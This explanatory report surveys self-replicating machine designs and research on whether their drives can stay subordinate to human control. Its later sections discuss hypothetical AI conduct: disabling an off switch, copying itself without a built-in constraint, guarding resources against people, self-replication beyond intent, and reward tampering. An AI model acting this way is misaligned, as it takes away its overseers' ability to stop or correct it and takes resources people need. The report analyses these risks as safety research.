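# Could self-replicating machines be built so that their drives do not compete with human interests?

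## What self-replicating machines are, and what the question asks

A self-replicating machine makes copies of itself that can in turn make copies. Bacteria and computer viruses do this, but nobody has yet built a factory or a robot that does it from raw materials. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such machines in the late 1940s. Engineers later became interested in them mainly for use in space, where a machine that could build copies of itself from local rock would save the cost of launching everything from Earth.

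A self-replicating machine or program, or replicator, must find energy, repair itself and copy itself, often with nobody nearby. Its designer therefore has to give it standing tendencies that resemble an animal's instincts. People have a stake in the same energy and materials, and they also want to be able to stop the machine. The question is whether a designer can build in tendencies that do not work against human interests, and whether they stay that way after the machine has copied itself many times.

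### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann (1951), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in 1948, showed a way around an old argument that no machine can copy itself. According to the argument, a machine would need a full description of itself to build a duplicate. Since that description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

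He pictured a machine in a reservoir full of simple floating parts of about a dozen kinds. The machine has four components. The constructor, A, builds any machine whose description it receives. The copier, B, duplicates any description without acting on it. The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order. The fourth component, I_D, is a description of D, which is shorthand for A + B + C. I_D does not include a description of itself.

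In each cycle, C has A read I_D and build a new A + B + C with an empty slot for a description. C then has B copy I_D, puts the copy into the slot, and releases the new machine, so there are now two copies of D + I_D. The machine uses I_D first as instructions to follow and then as text to copy. This avoids the regress because B copies I_D directly, so I_D doesn't have to include a description of itself.

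In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) put the copying of the description before the building, but the result is the same. The copying step is still necessary. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) points out that a constructor that only receives its own description will build a twin, but the twin can't build anything until it is given a description from outside. Living cells turned out to follow the full scheme. Freitas and Merkle match ribosomes to the constructor, the enzyme DNA polymerase to the copier, regulatory molecules to the controller, and DNA to the description, though they admit the match is only rough.

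*From Idea to Reality*, a history of the period, explains that von Neumann also wanted machines to do something useful besides reproducing. So he let the description cover an extra machine, F, which the replicator makes along with each copy. He noticed that a random change in the part that describes D will usually stop the machine's line from reproducing. If the change is in the part that describes F, the resulting machine still reproduces, but it and its descendants make F′ instead. This matters for drives because a rule such as "stop copying when told to" also plays no part in copying. Unless the designer somehow ties the rule to that process, an error could delete it and leave a machine that can still reproduce.

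### Factories, assemblers, programs, and the idea of closure

The same logic can work in factories, molecular machines and software. A self-replicating factory would use ore and sunlight to make products, including another factory. A molecular assembler, still hypothetical, would build things by putting reactive molecules in place one after another. Software replicators are already common. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions quines, which are programs that output their own code, and Tierra, a simulated computer in which the ecologist Tom Ray let self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. Computer worms are also software replicators, including the one Robert Morris released on the Internet in November 1988.

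Self-replicating software came first because a computer supplies nearly everything a program needs to copy itself, and no materials have to be mined. The engineer Konrad Zuse, who tried to build a self-reproducing assembly machine around 1970 and gave up in 1974, called what the surroundings contribute the *Rahmen*, or frame. According to *More Recent Developments*, a survey of work since the 1960s, Zuse judged a replicator's autonomy by how complex a frame it required. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes an extreme case, a row of finished robots that each lack only a fuse. The first robot "reproduces" by plugging a fuse into its neighbour. In a sense it has made a copy of itself, but nearly all the work was done in building the row of robots.

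Engineers use the term closure for the share of a replicator's parts, materials, energy and instructions that it can supply itself. Closure can be high in one respect and low in another. For example, a factory that mines and smelts everything it needs but depends on people on Earth to direct each step has closure of matter but very little closure of information.

Closure of parts can fail because every part needs machines to make it, and those machines have parts that must also be made. Freitas and Zachary (1981) give a test based on the average number of new parts that must be added to the design to make each part. If the average is one or more, the parts list grows forever and closure is impossible. If it is below one, the list stops at a finite length. An average of one half, for example, doubles the length of the original list.

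Freitas and Zachary calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a machine would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. A factory designed around 18 chemical elements needs 45 kilograms to supply all its own materials (complete materials closure), while one that uses the 84 elements of American industry needs 2,984. Both pass 90 per cent closure at between 2 and 14 kilograms, so most of the soil is needed for the last 10 per cent. It may therefore be cheaper to ship in the remainder as "vitamin parts" (microchips, ball bearings, precision instruments), which would also give people control over parts the machine needs.

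### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed design for a physical replicator dates from the summer of 1980, when NASA brought engineers and scientists to the University of Santa Clara for ten weeks to study automation in space. Four of them formed a team on replicating systems after the agency's head, Robert Frosch, insisted that somebody take the subject seriously. According to Freitas and Merkle, NASA's next leadership declined to fund the plan. The design has not been built, but it is still a useful example because it is specific.

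In the design, a "seed" of 100 tons lands on the Moon, roughly the combined lunar payload of four Apollo missions. Robots emerge, put up a small solar array and level the ground. Five paving robots use focused sunlight to melt the soil into slabs of basalt, and on this floor the others unfold a circular factory 120 metres across. Unpacking takes a year. Mining robots then dig a ring-shaped pit around the site and carry the soil to a chemical plant, which separates out the useful elements. A fabrication section casts and cuts parts, and an assembly section fits them together into machines. A roof of solar cells three or four metres up powers the factory, and a computer at its centre directs it. The design allots 272 billion bits of memory to a description of the factory and its site. This description corresponds to von Neumann's I_D.

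The factory can make 100 tons of its own components each working year. It can use them to expand, to make products for people, or to build new seeds to send elsewhere on the Moon. NASA called its figures crude estimates and offered the design as a proof of principle, which seems the right way to read it.

### What doubling does

If a factory builds one copy of itself a year, and every copy does the same, the number of factories doubles each year. A single landed factory becomes 1,024 after ten years and 1,048,576 after twenty. At 100 tons each, the factories would then weigh about 105 million tons in total.

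NASA's growth table shows 524,288 units at year 20, half as many, because nothing replicates during the first year of unpacking. The table counts working years, each of which takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory is idle during the lunar night. Growth is still exponential with both adjustments.

This curve makes the idea attractive. According to Freitas and Merkle, a NASA working group estimated in 1979 that an ordinary 100-ton plant on the Moon would take 6,000 years to produce a million tons of solar cells, while a replicating one would take fewer than 20. The curve is also the main reason for worry. NASA estimated that about three billion seeds would cover the Moon's entire surface, and a population that doubled every year would pass that number during its thirty-second year.

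Growth would fall behind schedule. The study cites a geometrical argument that factories packed side by side can keep doubling only for about as many generations as each factory has sides. After that, the factories in the middle have no free edge to build on, and growth slows to the pace at which the outer rim expands. Transport corridors through the settlement could delay this. Either way, crowding and scarcity limit growth only after the machines have used the ground.

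### How far physical replicators have come

The NASA team proposed to develop the factory in stages. In Phase A, a robot would assemble a duplicate of itself from ready-made parts, copy its program into the duplicate and switch it on. The duplicate would then have to do the same, which the team called the Fertility Test. In Phase B, the robot would also make useful products. In Phase C, it would receive only bars and sheets of metal, and in Phase D, only soil and ore.

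By 2026 the published hardware had not clearly completed Phase A. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe robots made of identical hinged modules that join by magnets, each with its own battery, motors and microcontroller. A five-module robot moved around until it had picked up five loose modules, which folded into a second robot, broke away and moved off. A three-module version did the same. But a person steered the parent throughout, telling it when to step forward or turn, and so did much of the job of von Neumann's controller. Zhang and colleagues report one success for each body shape and have not tested whether the offspring can reproduce. They say earlier electromechanical work was largely limited to simulation or partly prepared surroundings.

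Another line of work starts from 3D printers. RepRap, an open-source printer, makes its own plastic parts. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (Ellery, 2016) lists the parts it could not make, including its metal rods, motors, electronics and sensors, and notes that it could not assemble itself. Microchips were the hardest part to make, because a chip plant uses some 30 different processes and no seed factory could carry one. Ellery nonetheless thought physical self-replication was "within reach", largely because of a printable electric motor he was still developing.

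Self-replicating software has advanced faster than physical machines. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes a program built on von Neumann's plan, in which a large language model replaces the extra machine F. The model writes new abilities, a compiler checks them, and those that pass go into the description, so descendants inherit them. If the account holds up, this replicator can revise its own description, an ability the lunar factory's designers could only discuss.

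### Drives, and what it would take for them not to compete

In this report, a *drive* is a machine's standing tendency to bring about a certain kind of state. The term does not imply that the machine feels anything. For example, the lunar factory has a drive for power if it extends its solar roof whenever it has less power than it needs.

A *programmed instinct* is a drive that the designer wrote into the machine, together with the conditions that switch it on and off. In NASA's plan, for example, the factory would grow until its capacity matched demand, then turn to production, and grow again only when demand rose. An *instrumental drive* is one that nobody wrote in, but that a reasoning machine adopts because it helps with almost any goal. Suppose the factory's computer has the sole task of producing solar cells, and it works out that it can't produce any without power. It might then start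 to guard its power supply against the people who want to cut it.

A drive is *subordinate* if it gives way whenever it conflicts with what the responsible humans want, including their wish to stop or change the machine. If controllers on Earth call off a half-finished seed, a factory whose drive to replicate is subordinate leaves it unfinished. A drive *competes* with human interests when the machine, in satisfying it, takes something people want or keeps them from controlling the machine. If a factory's mining pit spreads into ground set aside for a crewed base, its drive to replicate is competing with human interests, even though the robots are only digging where their program sends them.

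With these terms the question comes apart into four conditions, and a design could meet some of them while failing the rest.

1. The machine's drives are the ones its designer intended. The computer that learns to guard its power supply fails here, and so does a factory whose growth rule contains a plain mistake.

2. Those drives rank below human goals. A growth rule might work exactly as written and still carry on through an order to stop, because nobody gave the order precedence.

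3. Copies inherit the drives and their ranking unchanged. Suppose one copying in 100,000 loses the rule about stopping. Twenty years of doubling involve 1,048,575 copyings, so about ten would go wrong. The faulty factories multiply as well, and the final population would contain roughly a hundred of them, even if the fault gave them no advantage at all.

4. Numbers and resource use stay within bounds. Every factory might be obedient and a perfect copy, each correctly building one more because its instructions allow it, and the million of them could still dig up ground that no one had meant to give away.

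## Drives written in by the designer

A household thermostat has a drive in the sense used here. It compares the temperature of a room with a temperature somebody has set, and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. It doesn't need to understand heat or comfort. A designer can build a replicator's drives from the same parts: a measurement, a target, and an action that brings the measurement closer to the target. But a factory that runs a mine and copies itself needs many such drives, and a way to decide which comes first.

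### Three layers of control

Georg von Tiesenhausen, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, outlined such a system in *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982). It controls a factory described in an earlier study, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's *Self-replicating systems* (1980), which works much like NASA's lunar factory. Von Tiesenhausen drew on a book about the evolution of the mind, and his three layers of control roughly correspond to an animal's reflexes, instincts and reasoning.

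The autonomous layer regulates the factory's internal state. It stores a model of the whole factory that gives the normal value of each important quantity, and it constantly compares incoming signals with this model. If a furnace overheats or the machines draw more power than the supply provides, the layer takes corrective action until the value returns to normal. It has no direct contact with the outside world. On a site that was fully known and never changed, it could run everything by itself, including replication.

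Real sites change, so the factory has an external layer of stored programs for dealing with changes, including programs for gathering material, maintenance, emergencies, rest and replication. A program starts only when a sensor reading passes a threshold. To keep the number of programs manageable, the layer sorts what it senses into a limited set of standard situations, each with a ready response. It also identifies objects by only a few features.

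A designer can adjust an instinct by changing its threshold, without rewriting the program it triggers. Suppose the replication program starts when the factory has 100 tons of spare parts and an empty site next door. If the designer raises the figure to 150 tons, the factory will copy itself less readily. The factory can also change its own thresholds. During an emergency that requires its full response, it raises the thresholds for all other instincts, so it wouldn't start building a copy in the middle of a power failure. A central processor with fixed priorities controls these changes.

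The designer leaves some of this layer's memory empty, and the factory fills it when it meets a situation that the autonomous layer can't handle alone. Von Tiesenhausen calls this "imprinting", the word biologists use when a newly hatched gosling learns to follow the first large moving thing it sees. What the factory learns this way becomes part of its fixed programs. The factory could pick up a bad trigger from an unusual first experience, much as a gosling that hatches in front of a person may follow that person.

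The optional intelligent layer can reason, solve problems and choose new actions in situations that nobody could have programmed for. Von Tiesenhausen blocks its access to the autonomous layer and lets it only coordinate and amplify the external layer, within priorities that the external layer sets. For example, it could decide where to dig next, but it couldn't change what counts as a normal power level. He puts it only at the level that manages a whole field of factories, partly to prevent conflicting actions. He doesn't explain how to enforce the barrier between the intelligent and autonomous layers, which would be hard if the intelligent layer ever helped to repair or redesign the machine.

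### What the copies receive

The first factory carries the complete instructions, including a master plan for the final layout of the field. It gives its copies only the subordinate programs, which are enough to run a single factory. It keeps the supervisory programs, which control how fast the field grows, how many factories it contains and when growth ends. It can also reprogram a copy whose instructions contain errors. Each copy may therefore be able to replicate without controlling how many factories are built.

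Since a factory replicates only during a planned phase, von Tiesenhausen suggests that it could afterward dismantle its copying equipment and use the parts for production. This is a stronger safeguard than a high threshold, because a faulty sensor can trigger the replication program but can't replace the missing equipment. But he adds that the factory could reverse this step by converting part of its production plant back to replication if more copies became necessary.

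The plan is less helpful on human control. Each factory's most basic responsibility is to keep itself fully functional, and von Tiesenhausen has this nominally override every other requirement. That rule would conflict with a human order to shut down, and his system doesn't yet rank the factory's instincts against human instructions, only against one another. The memorandum's closing list of problems for further work includes how much people should intervene, at what points and in what form.

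### Set points and open-ended drives

The designer also has to decide when a drive has had enough. Suppose a machine gives each outcome a score, u, and acts to make the score as high as it can. Let x be the number of copies. One way to write the drive is

u = −(x − x*)²

where x* is a target, or set point. Another is simply

u = x

which is open-ended.

For example, a factory with a set point of 20 copies scores −100 with 10 copies and −81 with 11, so the eleventh copy is worth 19 points. The twentieth is worth only 1 point, and a twenty-first would lose a point. Forty copies score −400, the same as none. The factory therefore has a reason to stop at 20, and to dismantle five copies if it ends up with 25. If its score were instead the number of copies (u = x), the thousandth copy would be worth as much as the first, so the factory would have no reason to stop while it could still find material.

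A set point for the number of copies limits the population only if it applies to the whole field of factories. If every factory inherits a drive to build 20 copies of its own, the first builds 20, those build 400, and those 400 build 8,000. The population keeps growing even though each machine stops when it reaches its set point. In von Tiesenhausen's plan, the set point applies to the whole field, and a supervisor tracks the total.

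Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that designers of AI systems should generally prefer set points, and should use several at once. In biology, homeostasis means keeping quantities such as body temperature within a healthy range. Pihlakas's machine is scored by a weighted sum of squared penalties, one for each objective, so it can't make up for a dead battery by collecting extra ore. Squaring makes one large failure count for more than many small ones. With equal weights, being 10 units short of one target adds 100 penalty points, while being one unit short of ten targets adds 10.

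Pihlakas expects such a machine to settle down once it is close to all its targets. It should also have little reason to resist a person who changes them, because the design assumes that targets may change. That would be valuable, but Pihlakas acknowledges that the details still need to be worked out and tested. Unreachable targets are another difficulty. If there is only enough ore for 15 factories, the drive for 20 is never satisfied and could draw effort away from everything else. Pihlakas thinks the machine has to be able to give up an objective in such cases.

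### The problem of making certain

A well-known objection to set points is that a machine can never be completely sure it has reached one. The factory may count 20 copies, but a sensor could be wrong, or one of the copies might have broken down since its last report. If the factory maximises its expected score, this doubt has a cost. For the squared penalty, the expected score is

−(m − x*)² − s²

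where m is the factory's average estimate of the number of copies and s² is the variance, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. When m equals 20 the first term disappears. The second is still there, and the factory can improve its score by reducing it.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that one of the 20 copies has failed. The expected penalty is 0.01. The factory wouldn't build a spare, because that would raise the expected penalty to 0.99. But it could build more sensors, send out inspection robots or put guards around the field. If these cut the chance of failure to 0.1 per cent, the expected penalty falls by 0.009. Even that tiny gain is a reason to use more resources if nothing else in the score penalises using them. The set point therefore limits the number of copies, but not the resources the factory uses to make sure it has that number.

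One reply is to make the target a range. If anything from 18 to 22 copies counts as a full success, the possible loss of one factory no longer matters. Three could still have failed at once, but this is much less likely, so there is less to gain from checking.

Another approach is to put set points on energy and materials too, so that the factory loses points if checking uses too much of either. This works only partly, because a squared penalty is almost flat close to its target. If the factory loses 1 point for going one unit over a set point, it loses only 0.0001 for going a hundredth of a unit over, so it would still go slightly over when it had something to gain. The excess stays small, provided that the designer has included every resource people care about.

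A designer can also give a machine a task that ends. Pihlakas points out that somebody who orders 100 paperclips probably doesn't need the bin to contain exactly 100 forever, since people will take them away. Similarly, a factory that has to build 20 copies and hand them over has less to guard than one that has to keep 20 in existence.

A commenter on Pihlakas's post raised a harder case, an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but also finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It is too lazy to build a fortress around the bin, but it could rent a server, copy its program without the part that makes it lazy, and have the copy build the fortress. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument. It predicts, so far without experimental support, that trained-in laziness wouldn't last in an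 AI capable of developing miracle cures.

Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, but denied that building the copy would have no downside for the AI. The AI would be responsible for whatever the copy did, and a properly built copy would take account of its maker's other set points. Pihlakas called homeostasis necessary for a safe design but not sufficient. That concession seems fair, but the reply depends on the AI already caring about being held responsible, a further drive that somebody would have to build in.

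Another commenter liked the design for agents of roughly human ability that don't produce large numbers of clones. A self-replicating machine fails that condition by definition. The lunar factory has some protection because it can only copy a stored description, so it can't deliberately leave out an inconvenient drive. A machine that can design its successors could leave one out, as the lazy AI does.

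### Tests of set points in AI agents

Researchers have trained simulated agents to pursue set points using reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. Training makes the actions that lead to high reward more likely. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) explains that in the homeostatic version, the reward is the amount by which the agent gets closer to its set points. An agent with a target charge of 80 per cent would earn reward for going from 50 to 60 and lose some for going from 80 to 90.

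In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), a simulated agent had to find two resources in an unfamiliar space and keep its internal levels of them at set points of 1 and 2. It wandered at first. After 8,000 iterations it was approaching the set point for the second resource, and with further training it walked straight to the resources. So an agent can learn a bounded drive, at least in a small and stable world.

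Language models provide a different kind of test because they usually receive their objectives as text. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) proposed tests for bounded and open-ended goals in simple grid worlds. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) replaced the grid with a numerical task for two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step, the model was given the current level of some quantity and chose how much to add, while random changes pushed the level up or down. The target was 100. The model earned 1 point for each unit added, but when the level was more than 10 away from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of deviation. The researchers ran each test ten times per model, for 100 steps each time.

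Both models largely succeeded when they had one quantity to control, but when they had two, both sometimes let one quantity run far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity, which finished 227 units too high. In another, it began increasing the amount it added by five units at a time, with a few interruptions, and finished almost 11,000 units too high. It was not exploiting a loophole in the scoring, because by the second-to-last step it was earning 325 points for what it added and losing about 110,000 for the deviation.

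The models also managed a renewable resource poorly. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest so much that it slowed regrowth, while GPT-4o mini let the stock recover fully and then took less than it could have. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including a tendency to repeat recent actions and a bias towards maximising one thing, but their tests can't distinguish between them. They report no overall failure rates, and both models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how often newer systems would fail.

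The tests also provide little evidence about a programmed instinct in the strict sense, because the models read about the target in their instructions and nothing in their construction held them to it. An ordinary control circuit would have managed both quantities easily. For a drive as simple as keeping a battery charged, this favours von Tiesenhausen's approach of putting the regulation in a fixed layer that doesn't depend on a reasoning system to remember the target.

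### Why a reward need not become the goal

Fixed rules are practical for charge and temperature, which a machine can measure directly. A rule for "leave enough ore for the people nearby" is much harder to write. Designers usually handle such cases by training the machine, which means they write the reward but not the goal the machine learns from it.

Suppose engineers train mining robots to recharge themselves, using simulated sites where the charging station always stands on the highest ground. They reward a robot whenever it charges. One robot might learn to look for the station, and another to climb. Both would earn full reward in training, so the engineers couldn't tell from the rewards which one a robot had learned. On a real site with the station in a valley, the robot that learned to climb would head for the nearest hill and run out of power.

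*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term goal misgeneralization for a system that does what its designers intended in training but pursues something else in use. It distinguishes this from specification gaming, in which a system does well on the designers' measure but defeats its purpose, as when a robot gets its reward by tampering with the battery gauge. Over a long task, even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many actions before anyone notices. Designers can reward each intermediate step as well as the final result, but most of the evidence that this helps comes from mathematics, where the steps are easy to check. The method hasn't been shown to catch an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

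Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applies the same distinction to brains in a series of essays called *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into two parts. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains drives specified by the genes, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge. Over a person's life, it uses rewards from the Steering Subsystem to gradually build up an understanding of the world and a set of wants. Engineers who built an AI along these lines would write the steering part themselves and leave the rest to training.

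On this account, a designer can write an innate drive exactly as intended and the machine can still develop an unexpected goal. Hunger is innate, but the desires to eat at a particular restaurant and to have money for the bill are not. People acquire those desires by experiencing rewards and learning what seems to lead to them. A machine's goals would likewise depend on its experience as well as its reward.

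Byrnes also points to what he regards as an unsolved problem in writing the drives. The steering part has to exist before the machine has learned any concepts. The designer can't just tell it to reward kindness to people, because nothing in the untrained network stands for "people" yet. Humans have social instincts, so evolution must have found a way around this, and Byrnes thinks working out how those instincts operate could help designers.

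The designer of a self-replicating machine would also have to decide what it copies. If it copies its trained network, its offspring start with the parent's learned goals, including any mistaken ones. If it copies only the reward and lets each offspring learn afresh, machines on different sites may learn different goals, even though each has an exact copy of the drive the designer wrote.

### "Artificial Id"

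Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, proposes making drive a separate component of an AI agent. People currently write much of the software that decides when an agent should start a task, try again or stop. Shkolnikov would give some of these decisions to an adaptive "id", which would determine whether the agent continues what it is doing, while a language model, the "ego", would work out how to do it. The terms come from Freud, but Shkolnikov uses them only to separate drive from reasoning.

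The experiment tests a small part of this idea. A controller with at most 20 adjustable numbers, far too few for general reasoning, moves a simulated body around a dish that contains food. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When it expires, a mutated copy of one of the surviving controllers takes over the body. No controller receives a reward or an instruction to look for food, but those that keep the body near food last longer and have more chances to leave copies.

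In the first version, a weak guidance signal already pushed the body towards the food. The successful controllers pushed backwards with a constant force, which happened to hold the body just inside the feeding area. Shkolnikov had expected them to learn to steer with their sensors. A hand-built controller that used the sensors did better, but selection had converged on the easier method.

Shkolnikov then made the guidance out of date, so that this trick no longer worked well. In three runs, the controllers learned to use their sensors and spent 68, 74 and 86 per cent of their time near food, compared with about 40 per cent for the best constant push. When Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food sensor, controllers that could no longer change spent less than 1 per cent of their time near food. Those that continued to mutate recovered and again beat the constant push in all three runs.

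These drives came from selection under survival conditions that Shkolnikov wrote, not from programmed instincts. The backward push shows on a small scale what a designer risks by letting a drive develop this way. But the controllers that couldn't change failed completely when the meaning of a signal changed, and a fixed instinct in von Tiesenhausen's factory could fail for the same reason. Making a drive more adaptable protects it against a changing world but gives the designer less control over what it becomes.

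Shkolnikov would let the drive adapt but restrict it with fixed permissions. The drive must not be able to give itself new permissions, create its own credentials or erase the record of its actions. Shkolnikov would also keep control of replication outside the drive, because shutting down one agent achieves little if its copies keep operating. Von Tiesenhausen's plan instead uses fixed drives to restrict the intelligent part of the machine. Nobody has tested Shkolnikov's full arrangement of id, ego and outer rules, and the dish experiment consisted of three runs with a very simple controller.

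## Whether intelligence produces drives of its own

Von Tiesenhausen's factory can run without its reasoning layer, but it would do better with the layer on an unsurveyed site. A designer who adds it has to consider whether a machine that can plan will develop drives nobody programmed, such as a drive to stay switched on. Several well-known scientists think this worry confuses intelligence with human nature. Their critics think such drives follow from having a goal and the ability to plan.

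### The argument that intelligence and drives are separate

The argument is that human drives come from evolution, since ancestors who wanted food, safety and status left more descendants. Intelligence, the capacity to model the world and plan, is different from these drives. A machine can have intelligence without having evolved, so it will have only the drives that people give it.

In *A Thousand Brains*, the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins bases this division on brain anatomy. *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a post on the blog datadoodle, reports how he explained it to the writer Sam Harris. The neocortex builds models of things like the feel of a coffee cup or the meaning of traffic signals, while an older part of the brain supplies hunger, sexual desire and the fear of death. Engineers would reproduce only the neocortex. Byrnes's split between a learning part and a steering part is similar,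 but in his account the learning part acquires new wants from experience.

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence, like horns, can help an animal survive but doesn't produce a drive to dominate. They cite female Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals and live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), also holds that goals are "extraneous" to intelligence. He thinks people who expect robots to depose their masters are projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto them.

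The first three steps are fairly secure. Even Bostrom (2012), a philosopher who did much to spread the opposite worry, accepts the third. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (one an agent pursues for its own sake). So both sides agree that an intelligent machine needn't want power for its own sake. They disagree about the fourth step, because a machine might still seek power as a means to something else.

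*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a more detailed version of the separation argument. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own parts and dies if it stops. Evolution has therefore given it mechanisms that steer it away from harm, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. A large language model, by contrast, produces text for somebody else. If the data centre loses power, the model stops and does nothing to restore the power. The staff and the hardware keep it running.

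The separation argument fits a chatbot well, but a self-replicating factory needs drives for self-maintenance from the start. At most, the argument could show that the machine won't add to them. Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that replicate, because selection among varying copies could give them selfish drives. Hawkins also discusses self-replication as a danger.

### How one goal leads to others

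*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, sets out the main argument against the fourth step. Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and copy itself, even if nobody programmed it to. According to the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, Omohundro also expected such a system to improve itself and keep its goals from changing. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it stays on, gets more computers and is never given a different task.

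In *A new theory of intelligence*, a review of Hawkins's book, Chace answers Hawkins with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a machine with no goals would be useless, and one with any goal will derive others from it, notably to go on existing. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made much the same point in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) when the writer asked him whether a chatbot has a survival instinct.

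Russell's best-known example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if somebody switches it off first. Suppose it scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise. There is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and if nobody does, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Its chance of success is then 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 per cent. If it disables its off switch before leaving, the chance rises to 99 per cent. A robot that chooses the action with the highest expected score will disable the switch, even though it scores nothing for surviving.

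Whether the robot disables the switch depends on the details. It will leave the switch alone if the time needed to disable it would lower the chance of success by more than about five percentage points, because the café might close. It will also leave it alone if its model of the world doesn't include the switch, or if the score includes a large enough penalty for tampering. In a similar example from Gallow, a machine that only has to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own mind, because that would delay the delivery.

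A machine can also copy itself to achieve some other goal. A robot that had to clean 10,000 solar panels within 30 days, at 100 a day, would finish only 3,000 by itself. But it might be able to build a copy of itself in five days from spare parts in a depot, and each copy could do the same. If all the robots only built for the first 15 days, there would be eight of them, and they could clean all the panels in another 12.5 days. The robot's goal is modest and has a clear end, and nobody gave it a drive to replicate, but it would copy itself because it couldn't meet the deadline otherwise.

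How much the robot copies itself depends on how the designer words the goal. If it has to finish as soon as possible, it does better to keep building until day 20, because 16 robots would finish more than a day sooner than eight. If it has to keep the panels clean indefinitely, another spare robot always adds a little security. A human crew may be relying on the same depot for its own repairs.

A self-replicating machine is more likely than most machines to develop an instrumental drive to copy itself, because it has the ability from the start. An ordinary cleaning robot, for example, can't copy itself because it can't build anything.

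### What the power-seeking theorems prove

These examples show that a goal can lead to self-protection or copying, but not how often it will. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) approaches that question mathematically. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

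They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for s itself and V*(s, γ) is the total that an optimal agent earns starting from s. The average is over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

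Turner and colleagues then ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. To define "most", they take a reward function, reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions make each action optimal.

For example, suppose a very patient robot can either be switched off or stay forever in room A or room B. These three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the robot does best to avoid shutdown in the other four. With 99 rooms instead of two, it would do best to avoid shutdown in 99 per cent of the possible orders.

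Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that maximise their average reward over time. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, because death leads to a single final screen while survival leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most of those reward functions are nothing like the game's real scoring.

The proofs assume a finite world and an optimal agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the power-seeking result to policies that fall slightly short of optimal. Even within the model, the action that leads to more power isn't always the best one. In one small environment, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a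 third of random reward functions.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents will take resources from others, and they say they don't yet understand when power-seeking policies disempower others. Their theorems don't cover copying either. A robot with several copies can probably bring about more outcomes than one without any, which suggests that copying would often count as seeking power. But the model has only one agent, so someone would have to work out how to represent the copies.

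### What the critics dispute

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that the theorems depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things like counting sheep. The agent can move around within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the two-room example, replacing the off state with ten Dreamland states would make Dreamland the best choice in ten cases out of twelve.

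The theorems alone are weak evidence that real machines will resist shutdown. If counting states is a good guide to how agents behave, designers can prevent that resistance by building a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would realise that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the theorems rely on it.

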